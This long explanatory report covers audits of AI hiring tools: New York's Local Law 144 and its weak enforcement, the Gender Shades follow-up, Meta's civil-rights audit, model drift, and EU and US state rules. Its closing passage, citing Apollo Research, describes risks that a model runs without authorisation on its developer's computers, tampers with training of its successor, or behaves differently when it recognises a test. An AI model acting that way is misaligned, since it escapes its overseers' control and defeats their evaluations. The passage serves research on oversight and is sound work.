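Some results also appeared more than once. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue's software by DCI Consulting Group, and the researchers think these probably shared some of the same analyses. This is legal because data can be pooled, but a reader who sees the same reassuring figures on four companies' websites could easily mistake them for four separate pieces of evidence. The repetition also means that the 116 audits are not fully independent, so the percentages above are less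 precise than they look.

The audits differed even in their basic arithmetic. An impact ratio is defined as a group's rate divided by the highest rate, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had chosen a different group for comparison. In some tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants printed beside it. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not find which job the employer used the tool for, which makes it hard for applicants to know whether the results apply to them.

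Some companies drew broad conclusions despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI, the firm behind the criterion audit, stated that tools had "passed" even when demographic details were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool, which may partly be because companies are less likely to publish a failure.

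### Validity, harm and the law

Even a complete and accurate set of impact ratios would not show whether the tool picks good warehouse workers. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 and be useless. A forklift-driving test might give women a ratio of 0.6 and still be a sound way to choose forklift drivers. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the lasting question about any screening device under civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

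To answer that question, the company needs a validity study. The simplest compares new employees' scores with how well they later do the job. Another checks whether the test is a fair sample of the work, as a forklift test might be for a forklift driver. New York does not require either.

The ratios also do not show whether the employer's cut-off does harm. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that a model's results show who ranked highly, but not who got an offer. Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the haulage company's recruiters then hire 10 of those men and 4 of those women. The tool's impact ratio is 0.8, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.4. To find out how much the cut-off contributed, the auditor would have to look at the applicants just below it and judge how many could have done the job.

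An impact ratio also cannot establish that an employer broke the law. Under Title VII, a large gap between groups is usually only the first step in a claim about discriminatory effects. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally good method that would have done less harm. A tool with a ratio of 0.6 may therefore be lawful, and one with a ratio of 0.9 may be unlawful. New York's audits also leave out age and disability, so a tool could have perfect ratios and still reject people illegally on those grounds. A lawyer advising the haulage company would want to see the ratios, the validity study and a record of the alternatives the company considered.

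## Publishing an audit, acting on it and knowing when it has expired

The haulage company's lawyer would need a written report to learn which version of the tool the auditor tested and whether anyone plans to fix it, because impact ratios alone don't include that information.

### What a usable report contains

With invented results, the main entries in a report on the career-break audit might read:

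| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target and version | Version 3 of the ranking tool, with the cut-off scores at all four depots from 1 January to 30 June |
| Criterion | The tool fails if a one-year career break lowers an applicant's rank by more than five places in a hundred in over 25 of 500 pairs |
| Access | The company's ordinary account with the vendor, and its records of applicants; no training data or weights |
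| Method | The auditor wrote 500 pairs of applications and ran them through the tool on 24 June |
| Finding | 41 pairs exceeded the limit, so the tool fails |
| Limits | The pairs show the effect of a career break, not how real applicants fared; the auditor did not test for disability |
| The company's reply | The vendor argues that recent experience predicts good work, but has supplied no evidence |
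| Repairs | From 15 July, the head of personnel has recruiters read every application with a career break; by 30 September, the vendor's head of product supplies a version that passes; by 31 October, the auditor repeats the test |

The repairs are the easiest part to leave vague. A vendor can "retrain the tool" without fixing anything, so the entry requires a version that passes the test. It also covers the months before that version is ready, when the tool would otherwise keep rejecting people. A real report should give a person's name beside each job title.

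The auditor can also grade the overall result. Birhane and colleagues report that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which audits how organisations handle personal data, gives one of four ratings, from high to very limited assurance, and then makes recommendations.

### Full reports, summaries and redactions

The board, the head of personnel and the responsible-AI group need the full report because they have to act on it. A regulator should be able to get it on request. Applicants and the public need at least a summary, which New York City's law requires employers to publish. The summary should give the version, the dates, the result for each criterion, the main limits and a way to complain. The auditor should write it, because a company reporting its own failure will be tempted to put the favourable results first. The vendor can see everything except the test applications, since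 it could otherwise adjust the tool to pass only those.

Companies usually want to review a draft before the audit is published. This is reasonable, because the auditor may have misread a log or revealed a security flaw. But a review can also change what readers conclude. The company might ask the auditor to replace "41 of 500 pairs exceeded the limit, so the tool fails" with "the tool performed within the limit in 92% of pairs". Both statements are true, but a director who read only the second would think the tool had passed. The company might also redact the number of applicants in each group as confidential, which would prevent readers from judging whether a low ratio is due to chance.

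A client can also weaken the findings before they are drafted, by limiting what the audit covers. HireVue set the scope of the audit it commissioned from ORCAA, and critics found the result too general to support any specific demand. Other audits never become public. Birhane and colleagues could find little about the effects of commercial audits by Luminos.Law, a law firm that markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential".

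The haulage company's contract could allow two weeks for factual corrections, let the auditor decide which to accept, and give the board both the first draft and the final text. If the company disagrees with a finding, it can say so in its reply, so that readers can compare the two. The report should show where each redaction was made and give the reason. Some developers of the most capable models keep a stronger right to redact, as OpenAI did in the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

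### Gender Shades and its follow-up

One well-known study tried to measure what happens after researchers publish an audit. The products it covered have long since changed, so its figures are out of date, but few later audits have been followed up as carefully.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Because existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, the researchers assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About 21% of them were darker-skinned women, compared with 4.4% in one existing collection.

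The three products classified 88% to 94% of the faces correctly overall, but darker-skinned women accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. Some of the African photographs were of lower quality than the European ones, so the researchers also looked at the South African portraits alone. These were similar in resolution to the European photographs, and the pattern remained. According to *Gender Shades*, every error that Microsoft's product made on the South African portraits involved a darker-skinned woman.

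In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three products again (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). They also tested products from two companies the first audit had not named, Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Error rate for lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
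| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months. The results show that the companies could greatly reduce the errors once they tried, and that poor photographs of darker skin did not make such errors inevitable. Improving the results for women with darker skin also lowered each product's overall error rate, so they did not have to trade overall accuracy for fairness.

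The comparison is much weaker evidence that public naming caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so both companies might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them deliberately rather than at random, Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit and Amazon because police were using its product.

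The researchers sent the other three companies the results privately on 19 December 2017, before the *New York Times* reported the named results on 9 February 2018. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and had updated figures ready for the researchers to present alongside their own. This fits Kun's model of accountability, in which a forum's questions can lead a developer to change a system before the forum reaches a judgement. But IBM knew that publication was coming, so its speed does not show that a private warning alone would have been enough. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so the audit as a whole probably prompted them to act. Naming three competitors together may have added to the pressure.

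The follow-up also showed why a company should not be the only one to check its own fixes. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

Even a real repair may fix only part of the problem. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition programs. When the task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. A repair can also cause new harm. To diversify its data, IBM collected photographs of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people who had uploaded them.

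### Which audits lead to consequences

Gender Shades was unusual among academic audits in having clear effects. In the research that Birhane and colleagues reviewed, the effects of most academic studies were unclear, and only 14% of the abstracts of studies auditing a product, model or algorithm mentioned accountability. Journalists had the most impressive record. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, a news organisation that specialises in technology, contributed to a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience tool for housing adverts. They also helped end the use of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities.

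Campaigners and lawyers often got results through the courts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithmic cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the non-profit law firm Foxglove helped to reverse the use of an algorithm to grade school-leaving exams. Regulators could impose penalties themselves, as when the Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

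Audits by consultancies rarely had visible effects. HireVue did stop using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

Birhane and colleagues concluded that an audit's goal, target, scope and communication matter more than when it takes place or whether the auditor is an insider. Audits did better when they named a specific target and asked for a specific change. In many of their successful examples, a court, regulator or public body could force the change. The haulage company's auditor should therefore address each demand to someone with the power to carry it out.

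The comparison between types of auditor is rough because the researchers looked at a few prominent organisations of each type and relied on public documents. Journalists and campaigners publicise their successes, while a consultant who persuades a client to withdraw a bad tool may have to keep it confidential. The study is therefore better evidence of how audits can work than of how often they succeed.

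### Facebook's list of repairs

Facebook's civil rights audit is a rare case in which a company later published what it had done about each group of recommendations. According to the final report, which Facebook published in July 2020, three employees helped the auditors full time and more than 15 others helped part time. Even so, civil rights leaders doubted that the company would act. "What we get is recommendations that they end up not implementing," said Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color for Change, as quoted in Associated Press' *Facebook civil rights audit*.

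In November 2021 the company, by then called Meta, reported on its progress. Austin (2021), in *Following Through on Meta’s Civil Rights Audit Progress*, gave the status of all 117 recommendations and actions:

- Meta had implemented 65.
- Another 42 were in progress or ongoing.
- It was still considering whether eight were feasible.
- It had refused two.

Because of the audit, Meta had set up a civil rights team of nine people and had begun designing a civil rights review for new products. But the total of 65 overstates how much the company did in response to the final report. According to Meta's full progress report (2021), the total includes steps that Facebook had already taken or was taking during the audit. Items marked "ongoing" may never have an end date, and a training course counts as much as a change to an algorithm.

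The number of unfinished items also understates their importance. Engadget's *Meta is still working on changes recommended in civil rights audit* reported that some of them concerned the most contentious issues in the audit, and that Meta had not committed to some changes on algorithmic bias. Meta's own civil rights team did the counting, under Austin, a deputy general counsel at the company. The count would have been more convincing if an outsider had checked a sample of the 65, and a due date for each of the 42 would have shown readers which were late.

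### How long an audit remains accurate

Suppose the haulage company's vendor makes all its repairs and then rebuilds the ranking tool on a language model rented from a provider such as OpenAI or Google. The provider can change or withdraw the model at any time, and the audit will then describe a system that no longer exists.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one audit over 13 months to see how well its results lasted. Language models from five providers read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, which made 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and added five more pitches in the last round, for a total of 248,400 queries.

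Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. It had favoured founders from elite universities, such as Harvard, by an average of €16,950, and in 2026, with an identical prompt, the gap was €12,966. Facchini also measured such gaps using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the amounts. On that scale, the elite advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names over white American ones disappeared.

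The changes in the nine effects Facchini measured were statistically significant when taken together (p = 0.005), but none was significant individually under the study's stricter test, which accounted for there being only 36 names. Five weeks later the elite advantage was 0.38, almost unchanged, so the fall over the year was probably more than ordinary variation. The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model, but Facchini's software did not record in 2025 which model had actually answered.

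The models that replaced the others also favoured elite founders, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than the rest and, when it did invest, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought most of the bias had gone. The two models were tested a year apart, so the difference may not be due to the new model alone.

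Customers may get little warning of such changes. Facchini compared the providers' published notice periods with what they did:

| Provider | Minimum notice in its documents | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None needed yet |
| Google | None for stable versions | Three and a half months |
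| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model | Two to three weeks | A removal date only |

None of the contracts that Facchini read guaranteed that a model would stay the same, though large customers may negotiate better terms. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a list of changes on its website, but a customer could not have learned of it from the model's answers.

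### Deciding when to audit again

New York City accepts a bias audit for up to a year. Facchini argues that a change to the model should trigger a new audit, whatever the date. Providers would have to announce changes in advance, keep fixed versions stable and name the model in every response. Companies that use the models should choose a fixed version where they can, log which model answers, and keep the exact prompt and scoring rules so that they can repeat the test. When a provider announces that it will retire a model, they should audit the replacement.

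Facchini also proposes auditing a whole family of models, because the elite advantage appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch. Such an audit would be a useful warning about what to look for in the next model, but it could not replace an audit of that model, because the size of the advantage varied widely. The haulage company needs to know whether the tool stays within a limit of five places, and it cannot determine that from the direction of the bias alone.

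Logging the model's name is not enough either. Between September and October 2026, the elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 while the name in its responses stayed the same. With only one repeat, Facchini could not tell whether the model had changed or its results varied from run to run. The study covers only one kind of decision, so it does not show how quickly an audit of a hiring tool would go out of date.

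The haulage company could watch for unannounced changes by running a fresh random sample of 50 of the auditor's pairs every month. Suppose 5% of pairs exceeded the limit when the tool passed its audit. If nothing has changed, six or more of the 50 will exceed it in only about 4% of months, so six is a sensible threshold for an alarm. The monthly check will catch a rise in the true share to 20% about 95% of the time, but a rise to 10% only about 38% of the time, so the company still needs full audits to detect smaller changes.

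The audit report should state what would make it expire. For the ranking tool, that would include a new version, a different underlying model, a new cut-off score, use for another kind of job, or a failed monthly check. The head of personnel would then have recruiters read the applications with career breaks again until the auditor had tested the new arrangement.

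## Enforcing a legal duty to audit

A company that audits its hiring tool voluntarily can stop whenever it likes. A legal duty should take away that choice, but how well it does so depends on seven questions:

- Whom does the law cover?
- Who decides whether a particular tool falls under it?
- Who may carry out the audit?
- What must the auditor measure?
- What must the company publish?
- Who checks that the company has complied?
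- What happens after a bad result?

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is a good test because researchers and government auditors have examined most of these points.

### Whom Local Law 144 covers, and who decides

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people for jobs in the city. It places no duties on vendors. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. The haulage company would therefore have to get an audit of a tool whose code and training data belong to someone else.

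New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways to meet this test: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Employers apply this test themselves. Two companies can use the same vendor's tool and only one of them may need an audit, because the test depends on how each company makes its decisions. Suppose the haulage company's personnel department writes down that the ranking counts for 30% of a hiring decision, and experience and the interview for 35% each. The ranking is then no longer the heaviest criterion on paper, so the company could conclude that it needs no audit. But applicants below the cut-off are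 still rejected on the ranking alone, and an outsider could discover this only from the company's records.

Groves and colleagues, in *Auditing Work* (2024), blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They found that of the 46 public comments in the last round of rule-making, thirteen came from civil-society organisations, including some of the researchers, seven from developers, six from employment law firms and four from audit firms. Labour unions barely took part. The number of comments does not measure influence, since civil-society groups sent more than developers did.

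### Auditors, publication and penalties

The auditor must be a third party with no financial stake in the tool or the employer, although the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The only comparisons the audit must make are by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers post a summary on their own websites but don't have to send a copy to DCWP, the city department that enforces the law. There is also no central register, so DCWP has no ready list of the companies that have had an audit.

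Applicants must also receive notice at least ten business days before the employer uses such a tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law. Applicants can then ask for a different process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

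An employer that gets a bad audit result only has to publish it. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so nobody has to repair or withdraw a biased tool. Its drafters expected that applicants would avoid employers with poor results and that reputational pressure would push employers and vendors towards fairer tools. DCWP's web page invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice. An applicant who thinks the tool itself discriminates has to rely on other laws.

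Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. If an employer's failure counts as a single violation, the maximum fine is $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500). If an audit costs $20,000, a company that cared only about the fine would expect to save money by skipping the audit as long as its chance of paying the maximum was below about 3.7%.

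Publishing an audit can be riskier for a company than withholding it. A low impact ratio on the company's website gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, which could cost far more than the city's fine for not posting. Wright and colleagues think lawyers may advise some clients to break the posting rule for this reason.

### What students found at 391 employers

Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits and notices in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

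| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also did not submit applications, to avoid harming their own prospects, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

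Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and only some of them involve breaking the law, so the figures cannot show that about 95% of employers broke it.

| Why an outsider might find nothing | Would the employer be in breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if that decision is wrong |
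| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be easy to see |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that have visibly complied but cannot tell how many should have. If a tenth of the 267 employers with New York jobs used covered tools, about 27 should have posted an audit, and the 14 posted reports would be roughly half of those required. If half did, the 14 reports would be only about 10%. Some cautious employers may also have posted audits they did not need, in which case these percentages would overstate compliance.

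With help from Consumer Reports, the researchers emailed the employers, but the 26 replies did not settle the matter. Twenty-three employers said that the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law.

Even documents that existed were hard to use. During unsuccessful searches, the students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. One employer had posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. Some apparent notices only stated that the company did not use such tools, or did not rely on them alone. The law can still cover a tool used alongside other factors, because the tool may carry the most weight.

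### What the auditors told Groves and colleagues

To find out what happens before anything reaches a website, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit regime, for four reasons:

- It relies on transparency, which does not stop an employer from using a biased tool.
- Its definition of a covered tool is so narrow that most companies considered themselves exempt.
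- Auditors struggle to get data from employers and vendors.
- Auditors disagree about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

The law's structure makes the shortage of data worse. The employer must obtain an audit, but the vendor often has the records, and the city has no power to make the vendor cooperate. A small employer has little leverage over a vendor with thousands of customers.

The interviews also suggest that the published audits give too favourable a picture. Auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below the four-fifths threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down its report before their study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool, but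 it did not answer the researchers' questions.

The auditors' accounts are weaker evidence than a count of withheld reports. Auditors profit when companies worry about bias, and the researchers could not inspect reports that clients had kept private. Some auditors with published audits declined to take part. Still, several auditors independently described clients withholding reports, and the penalties give those clients a plausible motive.

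### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement system "ineffective".

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. State auditors therefore made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints and enquiries. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that, in one case, staff told the caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law.

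The failed calls undermine a defence the city offered a few months earlier. In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). If most callers never reach the department, a small number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers comply. Even if every call got through, the telephone line would not help applicants who do not know that software rejected them.

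State auditors also repeated a DCWP review of 32 companies with published bias audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Some companies may have had more than one potential violation, so the count does not mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law.

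A plausible explanation for the difference is that DCWP decided whether the companies had complied without using its formal workbook for such investigations or its arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. Mayuga had already said that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law.

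Both reviews had a more basic limitation. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had posted an audit. An employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing could not have appeared in the sample. The reviews therefore show how well DCWP examined companies that had posted audits, but not how many other employers used covered tools without posting one.

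DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, more technical help and checks on whether employers had renewed their audits each year. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state auditors had found. These refusals matter more than the promises because they leave employers that disclose nothing in much the same position as before.

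Sources disagree about whether the law lets DCWP investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that it does not. According to Timko and Schmidt, the state auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it. The auditors' reading seems more likely to be right, since DCWP had reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints about each one.

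### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP around the start of 2026. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, gave the department more money. In May, Levine told the City Council that the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the most in its history (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). It would gain 181 posts in stages by the 2029 financial year.

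Levine described many enforcement actions, including $5 million from three delivery apps for underpaying workers and a $1.5 million settlement with Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over work schedules. He also described cases against employment agencies, which Local Law 144 covers, but did not connect them with hiring software. None of the actions was brought under Local Law 144, and he did not mention the law. DCWP could have been investigating employers privately, but it readily publicises its successes and would probably have announced a fine.

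By the autumn, Levine was speaking more about AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that he had set out a strategy based partly on enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list the AI they use, including automated hiring tools, because the department was becoming more aggressive and had a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale defends companies in such investigations, so its warnings also advertise its services. Most of the priorities it described were consumer matters, such as personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

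New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring and management tools affect employees. A bill from May, New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP. The office's complaints process would cover consumer-protection laws, so it might not help job applicants. Neither measure would give DCWP a list of the employers that use covered tools.

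### How the European Union divides the work

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires outside audits of the largest online platforms. Its AI Act, however, lets the makers of many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own products.

| Question | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act, for hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Employers and employment agencies | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Mainly the system's provider, with some duties for employers |
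| Who decides? | The employer | The European Commission | The provider, which must document any claim that its system is not high-risk |
| Who assesses? | A third party with no financial stake | An independent audit organisation | The provider |
| What do they assess? | Impact ratios by sex and race or ethnicity | Compliance with the platform's duties under the Act | Risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, among other things |
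| What is public? | A summary on the employer's website | The audit report and the platform's response, with confidential parts removed | An entry in an EU database |
| Who checks? | DCWP | The European Commission | National authorities |
| What follows a bad result? | Publication | A written response, and possibly a fine from the Commission | The provider must fix the system before selling it |

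Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the platform pays for a yearly audit. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months. The same organisation cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules are stricter than New York's, but the platform still chooses the auditor.

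The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must explain any part it could not examine or judge. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to explain in writing how it will carry them out, or to justify refusing and describe what it will do instead. New York's employers have no such duty to reply. The parts of a European report where the auditor gave no opinion deserve close reading, because a platform can appear to have few failings if the auditor could not judge the most contentious duties.

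Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission also decides which platforms are large enough to fall under the rules, whereas an employer in New York can decide for itself that it is exempt and take no action. A platform that disagrees with the Commission has to challenge the decision in court. The online retailer Zalando did so and lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue ticks, keeping an inadequate record of adverts and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission opened that case in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024. The first audit reports under the Act came out later that year, so those reports could not have prompted the investigation. The fine shows that the regulator can act on its own evidence,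 but it does little to show that the audits work.

The AI Act puts most of the burden on the company that builds the tool. Outside bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems and products that already need outside certification, such as medical devices. The maker of a hiring tool assesses its own quality system and technical documents against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration of conformity. National authorities can later demand the documents. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies).

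That is closer to an internal review than to an outside audit. The advantage is that the duty falls on the company that has the data and can change the tool. The vendor also cannot avoid the rules just by saying that its customers' recruiters make the final decision. A vendor may argue that a tool does only a narrow, low-risk task, but it must write down its reasons, and a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so the haulage company's tool would be covered. The weakness is that a vendor may misjudge its own product, and no independent party has to check it before it goes on sale.

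The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The law as passed set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties covering hiring tools and most other listed high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Vendors should confirm the date that applies to them in the amended text.

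### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly avoided compulsory bias audits for hiring tools. Illinois instead makes employers liable for the outcome. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), since 1 January 2026 employers there violate civil-rights law if they use AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group. The law also bans the use of postcodes as a proxy for such groups and requires employers to disclose their use of AI to employees. But the state has postponed the rules on how to give that notice, so employers must give it without detailed instructions.

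Connecticut's law, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, draws on New York's framework but does not require an audit. Employers will have to tell applicants and employees the tool's name and purpose, what personal data it analyses and where the data comes from. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to explain the main reasons for an unfavourable decision. Using a tool will not be a defence against a discrimination claim, although courts may consider evidence that the employer tested it for bias.

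California regulates hiring software through two sets of rules. Its civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated decisions and make an employer's testing relevant in a dispute. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require notices and, in many cases, a way to opt out, but only for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. Companies may therefore argue about how large a role their recruiters play, much as they do in New York.

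A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI intended to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone do not prove intent. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 requiring impact assessments for high-risk systems, but delayed its start in 2025.

Liability for outcomes has an advantage over New York's approach, because an employer can be punished for discrimination even if its paperwork is perfect. But applicants have to suspect discrimination before they can sue, and few will see enough of the data to suspect it. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to test for discriminatory effects even where no law requires an audit. An employer that does so will have useful evidence but can keep an embarrassing result to itself.

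### Is a weak mandate better than none?

Supporters of a law like New York's can point to what the public has learned from it. Gerchick and colleagues could expose random test scores and missing demographic data in 116 audits because employers had posted the reports. The city had given DCWP a law to enforce, so the State Comptroller could criticise how it did so. Other legislators can now see that compliance is almost impossible to measure when employers decide whether the law applies to them. A stronger law drafted without this experience might have repeated the mistake on a larger scale.

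The law also led some employers to change their behaviour, including the company that stopped using its tools for New York jobs. This helped applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the tools were fairer. Nobody knows whether they were, because Local Law 144 does not require employers to measure bias in human decisions.

However, the law can punish openness. DCWP and the state auditors looked for faults only among companies that had posted audits, and an employer that publishes a low ratio also risks a lawsuit. If employers with bad results stay silent, the public record will make hiring tools look fairer than they are, and applicants could end up worse informed than if there were no audits. Politicians may also feel that they have dealt with the problem. This is hard to prove, but Connecticut borrowed the framework without the audit, which suggests that a weak law does not necessarily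 lead to stronger ones.

So far, Local Law 144 has helped researchers and legislators more than job applicants. It is better than nothing as an experiment if someone uses the results to improve it, but it is much harder to defend as a permanent protection, because the reassurance it offers depends on reports that employers can avoid publishing.

A public register would be an inexpensive improvement. Every sizeable employer would have to file either an audit or a signed statement, with reasons, that it used no covered tool, and DCWP could check a random sample of both. The haulage company would have to state in writing that its ranking counted for only 30% of each decision, and an inspector could compare that statement with the applications its recruiters had never opened.

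## Auditing the companies that build the most capable models

A hiring tool harms applicants only when an employer uses it, so an auditor can find most of the important problems by examining the tool in use. A company that builds the most capable models, however, can cause harm before it sells anything. For example, an inspection of the finished product would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

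### Why testing a released model is not enough

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. But until recently, outside testers often got only the final version, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this is too late:

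- Some of the worst risks arise while the company is using a model internally. The model might start running without authorisation on the company's computers, or tamper with the training of its successor.
- Much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and what staff do about worrying behaviour.
- A model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

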